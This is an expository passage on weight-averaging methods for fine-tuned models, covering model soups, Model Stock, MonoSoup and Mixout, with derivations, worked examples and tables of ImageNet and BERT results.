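Suppose k runs start from the same θ0, and run i ends at θᵢ = θ0 + Δᵢ. A uniform soup averages all of them:

θ_soup = (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k = θ0 + (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k

One bad model can spoil a uniform soup. A greedy soup guards against this by testing each ingredient:

1. Set aside some of the training data for validation (about 2% of ImageNet's training set in the original experiments).
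2. Rank the models by validation accuracy and start with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average and measure validation accuracy again.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen, and otherwise leave it out.
5. Go on to the end of the list.

Since the procedure starts from the best single model, the result cannot score below that model on the validation data.

In the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times, randomly choosing the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and data augmentation for each run. This model cuts images into larger patches than ViT-B/16. The greedy procedure kept five of the 72 models. The OOD average covers the four ImageNet variants and ObjectNet.

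| Model | ImageNet, ID (%) | OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (by ID accuracy) | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Ensemble (averages the models' outputs) | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The two best single models differ by half a point in ID accuracy and by four points in OOD accuracy, so choosing a model by ID accuracy gives little control over its OOD accuracy. The greedy soup beats the better of the two by 0.7 points ID and 2.9 points OOD. The uniform soup has a larger OOD gain over that model but is 0.4 points worse ID.

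The soups also improve on the weights the runs started from. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.4% ID and 46.2% OOD accuracy for those weights, so the greedy soup's OOD accuracy is about 4.5 points higher.

The gains were smaller with a much larger model. Wortsman and colleagues made 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, a classifier that Google had pretrained on its JFT images, and the greedy procedure kept 14 of them. The soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, and 85.02% OOD. The single model with the best validation accuracy reached 90.72% on ImageNet and 84.38% OOD.

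Both kinds of soup also do better than interpolating any one ingredient with WiSE-FT, and lie beyond every individual model's curve of ID against OOD accuracy. With data augmentation fixed, changing the other settings often barely moves this curve, which had suggested that no choice of them could improve on it. Interpolating a soup back towards the starting weights raised OOD accuracy further, so the two kinds of averaging seem to remove different errors.

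### Which errors averaging removes

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain soups by comparing them with ensembles. An ensemble runs every model and averages the outputs. As with interpolation, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result when they are close together, with a difference that shrinks with the square of the distance between them. This allowed them to adapt a standard result about ensembles. For M models from runs of the same kind, and with squared error as the loss, the expected OOD error of the averaged model is

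error = bias² + var/M + cov·(M − 1)/M + O(δ²),

where the first three terms are averages over the test data.

- **Bias** is the correct answer minus the mean prediction over all possible training runs, so it is the error that the runs have in common.
- **Variance** (var) is the mean squared difference between one run's prediction and that overall mean.
- **Covariance** (cov) is the mean product of two runs' deviations on the same input. It equals the variance when the models always agree, and it is zero when their deviations are unrelated.
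- **Locality** (δ²) is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and the ingredient furthest from them. If it is large, the soup no longer behaves like an ensemble and the formula tells us little.

Ignoring the locality term, averaging M models lowers the expected error by (var − cov)·(M − 1)/M compared with a single model. Suppose bias² is 0.10 and the variance is 0.20, so one model has an expected error of 0.30. Near-identical models might have a covariance of 0.19, and more diverse ones 0.05.

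| Number of models | Error, near-identical models | Error, diverse models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| No limit | 0.290 | 0.150 |

Averaging two diverse models gives a lower error here than averaging any number of near-identical ones. Averaging ten near-identical models reduces the error by only 3%, because their deviations point in the same direction and don't cancel. The error in either column cannot fall below 0.10, because averaging does not reduce bias.

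Whether a soup helps therefore depends on the kind of shift. Bias dominates when the relation between inputs and labels changes. In ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits, colour predicts the label in training, but the relation is reversed in the test data. Every run learns to rely on colour, and Ramé and colleagues found that averaging fails there. When the inputs are of a new kind, variance dominates, because the training data do little to determine the predictions, so predictions vary between runs. Ramé and colleagues prove that variance grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs in an idealised case, a very wide network whose training examples hardly influence one another.

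If every fine-tuning run reduces the model's accuracy on sketches in the same way, the damage is bias, and averaging those runs can't repair it. Interpolating with the pretrained weights θ0 can, because they don't have the damage. The two Turkish speech models in the previous section are probably an example.

Ramé and colleagues derived DiWA from this analysis as a way to lower the covariance. It averages models from separate runs that share a starting point but differ in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, augmentation and training length, with all settings kept within mild ranges. They report that DiWA improved on the best previous results on all the real-world datasets in DomainBed.

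The theory treats a soup as an approximation to an ensemble, so it doesn't explain why soups sometimes do better. When Wortsman and colleagues selected ensemble members greedily too, the ensemble reached 81.90% ID and 49.44% OOD, against 81.03% and 50.75% for the greedy soup. For two models mixed in shares 1 − α and α, they derived an approximation to the difference in loss:

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½α(1 − α)·[−L″_soup(α) + V]

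L″_soup(α) is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models. This term favours the soup when the loss is bowl-shaped along that line. V measures how much the two models' class scores differ, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities, and always favours the ensemble. V is small when the models are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences well except at very high learning rates. Ensembles also bring a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, while soups do not.

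### Why the models need a shared start

Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights then combines units that do different things. Take a network with two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and replaces negative results with zero. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so its output is always x. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, with input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), so its output is also x. Averaging A and B makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

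Fine-tuning from a common θ0 largely avoids this, because each unit already has a role and small updates rarely change it. Starting from the same random weights isn't enough on a hard task. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two networks started from the same random weights but trained on ImageNet data in different orders. Averaging them failed unless they had also shared the early part of training.

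Language models behave the same way. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models independently from scratch and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. A single model with 300 million parameters averaged about 58% accuracy. Averaging the weights of two models gave 35.4%, and averaging four gave 34.7%. Guessing would give about 33%. Averaging the models' outputs instead gave 60.4% with two 300-million-parameter models and 62.5% with four, so the models had complementary knowledge that weight averaging destroyed.

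Kim and colleagues then started several runs from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, and continued training on mathematical text. This time the soup worked. A soup of eight runs averaged 41.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.6% for an ensemble of the same runs and 35.8% for a single run.

Models that start from the same weights can average well even when their training differs a great deal. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) took one image model and trained four copies further, each with a different self-supervised objective, which needs no labels. One copy learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and another learned to give two altered versions of an image similar features. They fine-tuned all four on ImageNet and tried 64 mixtures. On each of eight test sets, the best model was a mixture and the worst was an unmixed model. The largest gains,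 about three points, came on artificially corrupted images. They also list earlier cases in which models from a shared start averaged well after training on different labelled datasets, for different rewards or against different adversarial attacks.

### Averaging along a single run

Averaging weights from different points in one training run takes less compute than training many models. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages checkpoints saved at intervals, such as one per epoch. SWAD, a variant from Cha and colleagues, samples weights much more often, over a stretch of training chosen by validation loss. An exponential moving average (EMA) updates at every step and gives recent weights more influence.

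These methods are all limited by averaging weights from a single run. Ramé and colleagues point out that such weights have the same settings, data order and augmentation, and differ only in the number of training steps. The models' predictions are therefore highly correlated, which puts single-run averaging nearer the left-hand column of the example above.

Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's success to flatness. Averaging tends to find weights around which the loss changes slowly, and such weights may generalise better. Ramé and colleagues object that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flatness directly, does worse than weight averaging on OOD data. *Model soups* reports results that support this objection. With CLIP ViT-B/32, SAM raised ID accuracy from about 79.2% to 79.6% but lowered OOD accuracy from 45.1% to 43.8%. Averaging the weights of two ordinary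 runs raised both, to 79.8% and 46.5%. Flatness may therefore contribute to the success of averaging, but it can't fully explain it.

Averaging within runs can be combined with averaging between them. Wortsman and colleagues found that soups still improved accuracy when each model in the soup was already an SWA or EMA average. In the ViT-G experiment, they kept two moving averages of each run's weights: a slow one that weights nearly all steps equally and a fast one that covers roughly the last thousand steps. The slow average usually gave the best single model, but the fast one gave better soups. This may be because heavy averaging within each run leaves less variance for the soup to remove.

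### Model Stock: two models and the angle between them

Model Stock, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only two fine-tuned models. It averages them and then moves the average back towards θ0 by an amount that depends on how well the two updates agree. As Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues set it out, each layer gets the weights

θ0 + λ·(Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2, with λ = 2cos φ / (1 + cos φ),

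where φ is the angle between the two updates in that layer. If the updates are identical, λ is 1 and the result is the plain average. A cosine of 0.5 gives λ = 0.67, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.33. If the updates are perpendicular, the layer returns to its pretrained weights. This amounts to a two-model soup followed by interpolation, with a separate α for each layer and no validation data.

A simple model of fine-tuning leads to the same formula. Suppose every update is the sum of a part D that all runs share and a random part ε that differs between runs. Suppose also that the random parts are equally long and perpendicular to D and to each other, which is nearly true of random directions in a space with millions of dimensions. Then

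cos φ = ‖D‖² / (‖D‖² + ‖ε‖²).

Averaging two updates keeps D in full and halves the squared length of the random part. The goal is to find the point closest to θ0 + D on the line between θ0 and the average. That point keeps a fraction ‖D‖² / (‖D‖² + ½‖ε‖²) of the average update, which equals 2cos φ / (1 + cos φ). Model Stock in effect treats disagreement between the runs as noise and shrinks the update more when they disagree more.

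In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) compared the options on one pair of CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) average covers ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Model | ImageNet, ID (%) | OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| First fine-tuned model | 78.2 | 41.3 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 78.4 | 41.9 |
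| Plain average of the two | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Search guided by ImageNet validation data | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-Sketch validation data | 77.2 | 51.9 |

The plain average does better than either fine-tuned model, but its OOD accuracy is still 3.7 points below the pretrained model's. This would be expected if fine-tuning damaged both models in mostly the same way. Model Stock recovers this loss and also has the highest ID accuracy. The step back towards θ0 contributes far more to its OOD accuracy than the averaging does.

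The last two rows show a method from Buades and Lisani that moves the two models and their averages towards or away from θ0 and keeps any move that raises validation accuracy. With a fifth of ImageNet-Sketch as validation data, the result also scored higher than Model Stock on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so a setting that suits one shift worked on others. With only ImageNet validation data, the method did worse than Model Stock on both measures. Its advantage therefore comes from OOD data, which developers often lack.

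### Diverse models or aligned ones?

Averaging should help more when the models differ more, according to the decomposition, and several results agree. Wortsman and colleagues found that the average of two fine-tuned CLIP models tended to exceed the pair's mean accuracy by more when the angle between their updates was wider. Gains were also larger when the runs differed in more than the random seed. A soup of two runs that differed only in seed had an OOD accuracy 1.4 points above the mean of its members. Soups of three runs with different augmentation gained 2.6 points at one learning rate and 4.5 at another. The third model explains only part of the larger gains, since going from two models to three should raise the gain by a third under the formula.

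Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They took 70 of the CLIP ViT-B/32 models from the original soup experiment and merged all 2,415 pairs with Model Stock. A substantial share of the merged models did worse than the better model in the pair, both ID and OOD. Merging improved both measures only for a subset of pairs, whose updates were well aligned. They also built a greedy soup that adds a model only if its update is similar enough to those already in the soup, without checking accuracy. It performed about as well as the ordinary greedy soup.

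Wortsman and colleagues compare the merged model with the mean of the two original models, while the later study compares it with the better of the two, separately for ID and OOD accuracy. Merging the model with the best ID accuracy (80.38% ID, 47.96% OOD) and the one with the best OOD accuracy (78.11% ID, 50.67% OOD) gave 79.39% ID and 50.53% OOD. The merged model falls short of the better model on both measures, so it fails the later study's test, but it beats the mean on both and is arguably more useful than either original.

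Alignment also matters more in Model Stock than in a plain average, because when two updates disagree, the rule returns the layer to θ0 and removes much of what the models learned about the task. Poor alignment may also indicate a model that is poorly suited to averaging. The 70 models include runs with high learning rates, which end far from θ0 and often do badly in any average, whereas the analysis of angles excluded those runs. The evidence that alignment matters also comes partly from layer-by-layer similarities in only one successful and one unsuccessful pair.

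The decomposition can be consistent with both findings. In the earlier example, averaging two diverse models with variance 0.20 and covariance 0.05 cut the error by 0.075, to 0.225. If the variance were 0.06, with the same bias and covariance, averaging would cut the error by 0.005, to 0.155. The higher-variance pair gains more from averaging but still has the higher error. So a wide angle can predict a large gain over the pair's mean even if a narrow angle predicts a good final model.

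Two models with similar weight updates can still make different mistakes on unfamiliar images, since alignment is the angle between the updates and diversity depends on the covariance of the predictions. The best models to average would be individually accurate, make different errors and have no region of high loss between them in weight space. A greedy soup tests the averaged model directly, but only on in-distribution (ID) data.

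Extra diversity seems to bring diminishing returns. In the main comparison by Fuller and colleagues, a uniform soup of ordinary fine-tuned models scored 30.9% on corrupted ImageNet images, against 28.7% for the best individual model in the soup. Using several self-supervised objectives raised the soup's score to 32.3%. The same change raised accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 30.05% to 30.15% and made no difference on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

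### MonoSoup: reweighting a single update

Public repositories usually hold only one fine-tuned version of a model, which rules out soups and Model Stock. MonoSoup, the method that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, tries to separate the useful and harmful parts of a single update. It needs no data and works on one layer at a time:

1. Take the layer's update matrix Δ and compute its singular value decomposition. This writes Δ as a sum of simple (rank-one) matrices, each with a strength σᵢ, from the strongest to the weakest.
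2. Estimate how many of these directions carry most of the update. With pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, the estimate is k = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), rounded to a whole number. It is 1 if a single direction dominates and equals the number of directions if all are equally strong.
3. Split the update into Δ_high, made up of the k strongest directions, and Δ_low, made up of the rest.
4. Compute ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², which is small when the strengths fall off steeply, and c = ‖Δ_low‖/‖Δ‖, the relative size of the weaker part.
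5. Set λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_high = 1 − λ_low, and replace the update by λ_high·Δ_high + λ_low·Δ_low.

MonoSoup keeps some of the weaker part because discarding it lowered accuracy on ImageNet and its variants. In a layer with ρ = 0.04 and c = 0.4, λ_low is 0.42 and λ_high is 0.58, which makes the new update about 55% as long as the old one. Because the two coefficients sum to 1, the method shortens the update whenever both parts are present, so some of its benefit must resemble that of ordinary interpolation with α near one half.

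Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report detailed results for four of the 70 CLIP models, those with the highest and lowest ID and OOD accuracy. Each cell below gives ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, in per cent. The last column shows a variant that, instead of estimating k, sets it so that the strong part holds 80% of the update's squared length.

| Fine-tuned model | Before | MonoSoup | Fixed 80% rule |
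|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ID accuracy | 80.38 / 47.96 | 80.34 / 48.94 | 80.03 / 49.95 |
| Highest OOD accuracy | 78.11 / 50.67 | 78.21 / 50.91 | 78.29 / 51.60 |
| Lowest ID accuracy | 74.99 / 38.64 | 77.38 / 45.22 | 77.76 / 46.54 |
| Lowest OOD accuracy | 76.53 / 36.71 | 78.03 / 42.78 | 78.55 / 44.21 |

The headline OOD gains of 7.9 and 7.5 points come from applying the fixed rule to the two weak models. The automatic version improves them by 6.6 and 6.1 points, but both remain below the starting weights' 46.2%. It adds only 0.2 points to the model with the best OOD accuracy.

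Whether MonoSoup matches a soup of many models also depends on which checkpoint it edits. When it edits the model with the highest OOD accuracy, it slightly exceeds the greedy soup's OOD accuracy, but its ID accuracy is nearly three points lower. A developer without OOD data couldn't have identified that model, and would naturally choose the one with the highest ID accuracy instead. With that model, MonoSoup reaches 80.3% ID and 48.9% OOD accuracy, below the greedy soup's 81.0% and 50.7%. This is still a good result for a method that uses one checkpoint and no further training.

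MonoSoup seems to do more than shorten the update. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues interpolated both the original models and their MonoSoup versions towards the starting weights. Averaged over all 70 models, the MonoSoup curve gave better combinations of ID and OOD accuracy than the WiSE-FT curve on each of the five OOD sets. The two curves should have coincided if MonoSoup only shortened the update.

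### Soups that fail or gain little

High learning rates are the best-documented reason that averaging fails. They move models far from θ0, and the loss can then rise on the line between the weights of two models that each perform adequately. Wortsman and colleagues saw this most clearly in text classification, where they fine-tuned BERT and T5 models 32 times per task with learning rates spanning a factor of 1,000. Uniform soups did no better than the best single model on any task, and some collapsed. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the best BERT-base model scored 59.1 and the uniform soup scored 0. The greedy soup avoided this collapse but beat the best single model in only 10 of 20 combinations of model and task.

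The gain from souping also depends on pretraining. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-22k gained less than CLIP did. Wortsman and colleagues report their best results for models pretrained on large, varied datasets. CLIP fits that description, but not every model that people fine-tune does.

A soup may also do no harm but bring no clear benefit. Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned a 421-million-parameter text model to answer multiple-choice questions, using the same recipe with four random seeds. On 743 held-out questions, averaging two of these models gained 0.4 points over the mean of the members, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +0.9. Averaging all four gained 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +1.3. But averaging pairs from a second recipe, which added training examples with altered option names, gained 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.6 to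 1.7. The questions were synthetic and resembled the training data, so the test was ID and can't rule out a benefit OOD.

The decomposition would predict this small gain, because the models already agree. In the study by Khan and colleagues, models from two of the seeds disagreed on only 9.5% of test decisions, and each model was right about 92% of the time. The Llama runs that gained 5.5 points from averaging also shared one recipe, but individual runs scored only 35.8% on average, which left far more error for averaging to remove.

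## What does Mixout do, and why does swapping weights at random act as a penalty?

Mixout mixes weights during training, whereas interpolation and model soups mix them afterward. At every step, the network runs with a randomly chosen subset of its weights at their pretrained values and the rest at their current values. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) proposed the method in *Mixout* to make fine-tuning large language models on small datasets more reliable.

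### From dropout to Mixout

Mixout modifies dropout, an older technique for reducing overfitting. At each training step, dropout switches off each neuron in a layer with probability p, which is equivalent to setting all of that neuron's outgoing weights to zero. This keeps the network from depending heavily on any one neuron.

Dropout also acts as a penalty on the weights' distance from zero, for the reason derived below. This does little harm when training from scratch, because the weights start near zero. Pretrained weights are often far from zero, so during fine-tuning the penalty pulls them away from θ0, as ordinary weight decay does. In Mixout, Lee and colleagues still select weights at random but reset them to their pretrained values instead of zero. Dropout is the special case of Mixout in which the replacement value is zero.

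One training step works as follows:

1. For each weight, draw at random whether to revert it (probability p) or keep it (probability 1 − p).
2. Build a temporary set of weights θ̃. A reverted weight is exactly θ0,ᵢ, and a kept weight is θ0,ᵢ + (θᵢ − θ0,ᵢ)/(1 − p).
3. Run a batch of training examples through the network with θ̃ and compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Use the gradient to update the stored weights θ. The stored value of a reverted weight had no influence on the output, so its gradient is zero at this step.
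5. Discard θ̃ and make a fresh draw for the next batch.

Dividing by 1 − p in the second step keeps each weight's average equal to its stored value. Suppose a weight was 2.0 after pretraining and is now 2.3, and p is 0.8. In 80% of draws the network uses 2.0. In the other 20% it uses 2.0 + 0.3/0.2 = 3.5. The average is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.3, the stored value. After training, the model can therefore use θ directly, without random swapping or any correction. Later papers write the rule differently, and some summaries leave out the rescaling.

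Lee and colleagues made one draw per neuron, as in dropout, so all the weights leading out of a neuron revert together. For simplicity, the formulas below assume a separate draw for each weight. Mixout needs a copy of θ0 during training, and the extra computation made Lee and colleagues' runs 32.5% longer than runs with dropout. Mixout makes a fresh draw at every step and keeps the anchor θ0 fixed, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues later relaxed both choices in GMixout.

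### Where the penalty comes from

Nothing in the procedure adds a term to the loss, yet on average the random swaps have the same effect as one. Write Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ0,ᵢ for how far weight i has moved. The temporary weight θ̃ᵢ is at distance 0 from θ0,ᵢ with probability p and at distance Δᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. Its mean is θᵢ, and its variance is

Δᵢ²/(1 − p) − Δᵢ² = (p/(1 − p))·Δᵢ².

The noise is therefore zero for a weight that hasn't moved, and its typical size grows in proportion to the distance moved.

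Now suppose the loss is quadratic, with Hᵢᵢ as its curvature in weight i. Random noise around a point in a bowl raises the average loss, because the loss rises more on the uphill side than it falls on the other. The amount is half the curvature times the variance. Noise in different weights is independent, so the cross terms average out, and the expected loss during training is

E[L(θ̃)] = L(θ) + (p/(1 − p))·½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ0,ᵢ)².

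The second term is a distance penalty similar to L2-SP, except that each weight has its own coefficient, (p/(1 − p))·Hᵢᵢ, instead of a common λ. The factor p/(1 − p) rises steeply, from 0.11 at p = 0.1 to 1 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0.8 and 9 at p = 0.9.

EWC takes its per-weight penalty coefficients from the pretraining task, whereas Mixout's come from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Mixout's penalty is therefore strongest on the weights that matter most to the new task, and it does not depend on which weights the pretrained skills need. If a weight drifts without affecting the fine-tuning loss, its curvature is zero and Mixout does not pull it back, whereas L2-SP would.

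If Mixout makes one random draw per neuron, it swaps or keeps all the weights leaving that neuron together, so the penalty also includes products of their displacements from the pretrained values. The general effect is the same.

### The theorem and its limits

Lee and colleagues proved a related result for strongly convex losses. These are losses that curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic bowl, so that for a constant m > 0 and any two points x and y,

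L(y) ≥ L(x) + ∇L(x)ᵀ(y − x) + (m/2)‖y − x‖².

For such a loss, Mixout satisfies

E[L(θ̃)] ≥ L(θ) + (m/2)·(p/(1 − p))·‖θ − θ0‖².

The proof sets x = θ and y = θ̃ and averages over the random draws. The gradient term vanishes because θ̃ has mean θ, and the last term becomes the total variance worked out above. The proof uses only the mean and variance of the random mask, so the result also covers variants that multiply each displacement by other noise, such as Gaussian noise.

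A neural network's loss is not strongly convex. It usually has flat directions, along which changing the weights doesn't change the loss, so no positive m exists. It can also have directions of negative curvature, where the quadratic formula gives a negative penalty that would become more negative as the weights move away from θ0. The quadratic approximation is weakest at high p. At p = 0.9, every kept weight is ten times as far from θ0 as its stored value, and a quadratic that fits the loss near θ may fit poorly that far out.

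Even for a strongly convex loss, the theorem gives only a lower bound, and the two sides can have different minimisers. Lee and colleagues write that the two sides are equal when the loss is quadratic, but that holds only if the curvature is the same in every direction. For other quadratics, the expression with Hᵢᵢ is exact. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new data, whether ID or OOD.

A small network with two hidden layers, pretrained on one set of handwritten digits and fine-tuned on another, shows the pull towards θ0. As p rose, Mixout left the weights closer to θ0, while dropout left them further away. Accuracy on the original digits fell from 99.2% to about 72% with Mixout, whatever the value of p, and fell further with dropout. Raising p in Mixout therefore kept the weights closer to θ0 without preserving more accuracy on the old task. One might expect this from a penalty that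 takes its coefficients from the new task alone.

### Illustration: one weight and a hundred

A made-up example shows how strongly a given p restrains the model. Suppose a prediction depends on a single weight with pretrained value 0 and an optimum of 1 for the new task, and let p = 0.9. With curvature h, the expected loss is

½h(θ − 1)² + 9·½hθ²,

which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The weight moves only 10% of the way to its optimum. In nine steps out of ten the network uses the pretrained value whatever the stored weight is, and in the tenth it uses ten times the stored value, which is exactly 1.

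The curvature h cancels, so if several weights each have their own optimum and don't interact, Mixout moves each one a fraction 1 − p of the way from its pretrained value to its optimum. Interpolation with α = 1 − p gives the same result.

Now let 100 interchangeable weights share the job, so that the prediction depends only on their average. All start at 0, and the loss is ½(average − 1)². The curvature in each weight alone is 1/100², because one weight barely affects the average. If every weight has the value θ, the sum in the penalty has 100 equal terms and the expected loss is

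½(θ − 1)² + (9/100)·½θ².

The minimum is at θ = 100/109, or 92% of the way. With n interchangeable weights, it is n/(n + p/(1 − p)) of the way, which gives 53% for ten weights and 99% for a thousand.

The difference arises because independent noise averages out. With one weight, the standard deviation of the prediction is three times its mean. With a hundred weights, about ten are kept at any step, each at ten times its stored displacement. The average over all hundred then has a standard deviation of only 0.3 times its mean.

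Large networks have many neurons that carry overlapping information, which may explain why they tolerate a high p. Even at a revert probability of 0.9, a model that can spread a change over many weights may keep most of it. Mixout discourages changes that rely on a few weights much more than changes that many weights share, so a high p does not guarantee a small update. The weights of a real network are only partly redundant, unlike the hundred perfectly redundant weights in the example.

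### The BERT experiments

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million weights, on four small tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks are to determine whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and how similar two sentences are (STS-B). The training sets range from 2,500 to 8,500 examples.

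Fine-tuning BERT-large on so little data was known to be erratic. One run could produce a good model and another a useless one, even if they differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the output layer. Lee and colleagues therefore ran each method 20 times per task, for three epochs (passes through the data) each time. The table gives the mean score on ID validation data, with the best run's score in brackets. CoLA's score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0.

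| Task | Dropout and ordinary weight decay | Distance penalty (L2-SP), λ = 0.07 | Mixout, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 56.5 (73.6) | 57.0 (70.4) | 64.0 (74.0) |
| MRPC | 83.4 (90.4) | 85.8 (91.0) | 89.0 (90.7) |
| CoLA | 38.8 (63.3) | 48.1 (63.9) | 57.9 (63.8) |
| STS-B | 82.4 (90.3) | 89.6 (90.3) | 89.4 (90.3) |

Mixout raised the mean on every task, and on CoLA by 19 points, but the best runs improved by at most half a point. The mean rose more because fewer runs failed. On CoLA, seven of the 20 ordinary runs ended at chance level, compared with one of the 20 runs with Mixout at p = 0.7, which averaged 57.4 overall. If the failed runs scored about 0, the successful ones averaged about 60 with or without Mixout, so nearly all of the gain on CoLA came from avoiding failures.

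Mixout helped only when p was high. On RTE, values below 0.4 did no better than light dropout, while values from 0.7 to 0.9 gave clearly higher means. Mixout had almost no effect on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples and on which BERT-large rarely fails. The mean was 93.5 with Mixout and a weak distance penalty, and 93.4 with dropout.

The new output layer has no pretrained values, so the runs in the table left it unregularised. Applying Mixout to that layer too, with its random starting values as the anchor, raised the RTE mean at p = 0.7 from 61.6 to 66.5, while dropout in that layer at the same rate lowered it to 57.2. An anchor can therefore be useful even when it contains nothing learned in pretraining, which suggests that Mixout has some effect other than preserving knowledge.

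### How much of the benefit survived

Two studies soon traced the failures to the training recipe. The first, *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), found a fault in the optimiser. Adam sets its step sizes using running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on, and standard Adam corrects for this. The version released with BERT omitted the correction, and most later work, including the Mixout experiments, copied that version.

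Without the correction, the step is too large by a factor of

(1 − 0.9ᵗ)/√(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

at step t, with Adam's usual settings. The factor is about 6.5 at step 10 and 3.2 at step 100. Three epochs on RTE take only about 235 steps, and the last of these is still more than twice the intended size. On a large dataset the factor soon approaches 1, which fits the absence of trouble on SST-2.

Without the correction, 24 of 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction removed most of the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues then tested Mixout again with corrected Adam, choosing p from five values between 0.1 and 0.9 and running 20 seeds. They scored the models on a held-out half of the validation data, so the gains can be compared directly with those in the original experiments, but the scores can't.

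| Task | Gain from Mixout in the original experiments | Corrected Adam alone | Corrected Adam with Mixout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | +7.5 | 69.5 | 71.3 | +1.8 |
| MRPC | +5.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 | −0.4 |
| CoLA | +19.1 | 63.0 | 61.6 | −1.4 |
| STS-B | +7.0 | 89.0 | 89.2 | +0.2 |

Only the gain on RTE is still noticeable, and with 139 test examples it amounts to two or three more correct answers. Training for longer without Mixout raised the RTE score further, to 72.3. The distance penalty did not noticeably help on any of the four tasks.

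Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach and reset the top few layers of BERT to random values before fine-tuning, which discards part of what the model learned in pretraining. This gave a higher mean than Mixout on all four tasks, including 72.6 on RTE. They concluded that the top layers were too specialised to the pretraining task to be a good starting point. If so, pulling those layers back towards θ0, as Mixout does, would be a mistake, at least for in-distribution accuracy.

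The second study, *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020), argued against two explanations for failed fine-tuning runs: forgetting, which Lee and colleagues had presented Mixout as a way to prevent, and small datasets. In failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near ln 2, the value for guessing between two answers, so the model had not learned the new task. The gradients were tiny in the lower layers and large only near the top. Failed models had also become much worse at predicting missing words, BERT's pretraining task, but restoring about ten of the 24 layers to their pretrained values often repaired this. The forgetting therefore seems to result from the failed optimisation, since the top layers kept changing while the rest of the network barely trained.

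To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three training sets to 1,000 examples. Many more runs failed when training lasted three epochs, but almost none failed when it lasted as many steps as on the full dataset.

Mosbach and colleagues trained for 20 epochs using Adam with bias correction, with no pull towards θ0. Over 25 seeds, their recipe reached a mean of 62.1 on CoLA with a standard deviation of 1.8, against 51.9 and 20.9 for Mixout. The comparison is less fair to Mixout than it looks, because the Mixout means match the published ones for p = 0.7 with a distance penalty, which come from the old recipe. Other Mixout settings reached 58 or more on CoLA. The comparison therefore shows that a sound recipe works better than Mixout with a faulty one. The retest by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence on whether Mixout improves a sound recipe.

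A later retest, *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023), was more favourable to Mixout on one task, CoLA. With corrected Adam, five epochs and ten seeds, Mixout raised the mean CoLA score from 64.5 to 67.1 and cut the standard deviation from 5.5 to 1.9. On RTE, the mean hardly changed (71.2 against 71.3) and the standard deviation rose from 1.8 to 3.2. The paper also measured how often two runs gave different answers to the same question, which can happen even when their scores are equal. Mixout reduced this disagreement slightly on CoLA and MRPC and increased it on RTE.

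Du and Nguyen, however, tested only p = 0.1, which is in the range where the original experiments found no benefit. By the formula above, the penalty at that setting is 36 times weaker than at p = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues tried high values but trained for only three epochs, so neither retest combined a high p with long training. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) has since revisited the method on image models, aiming to improve OOD accuracy, which none of the BERT studies measured.

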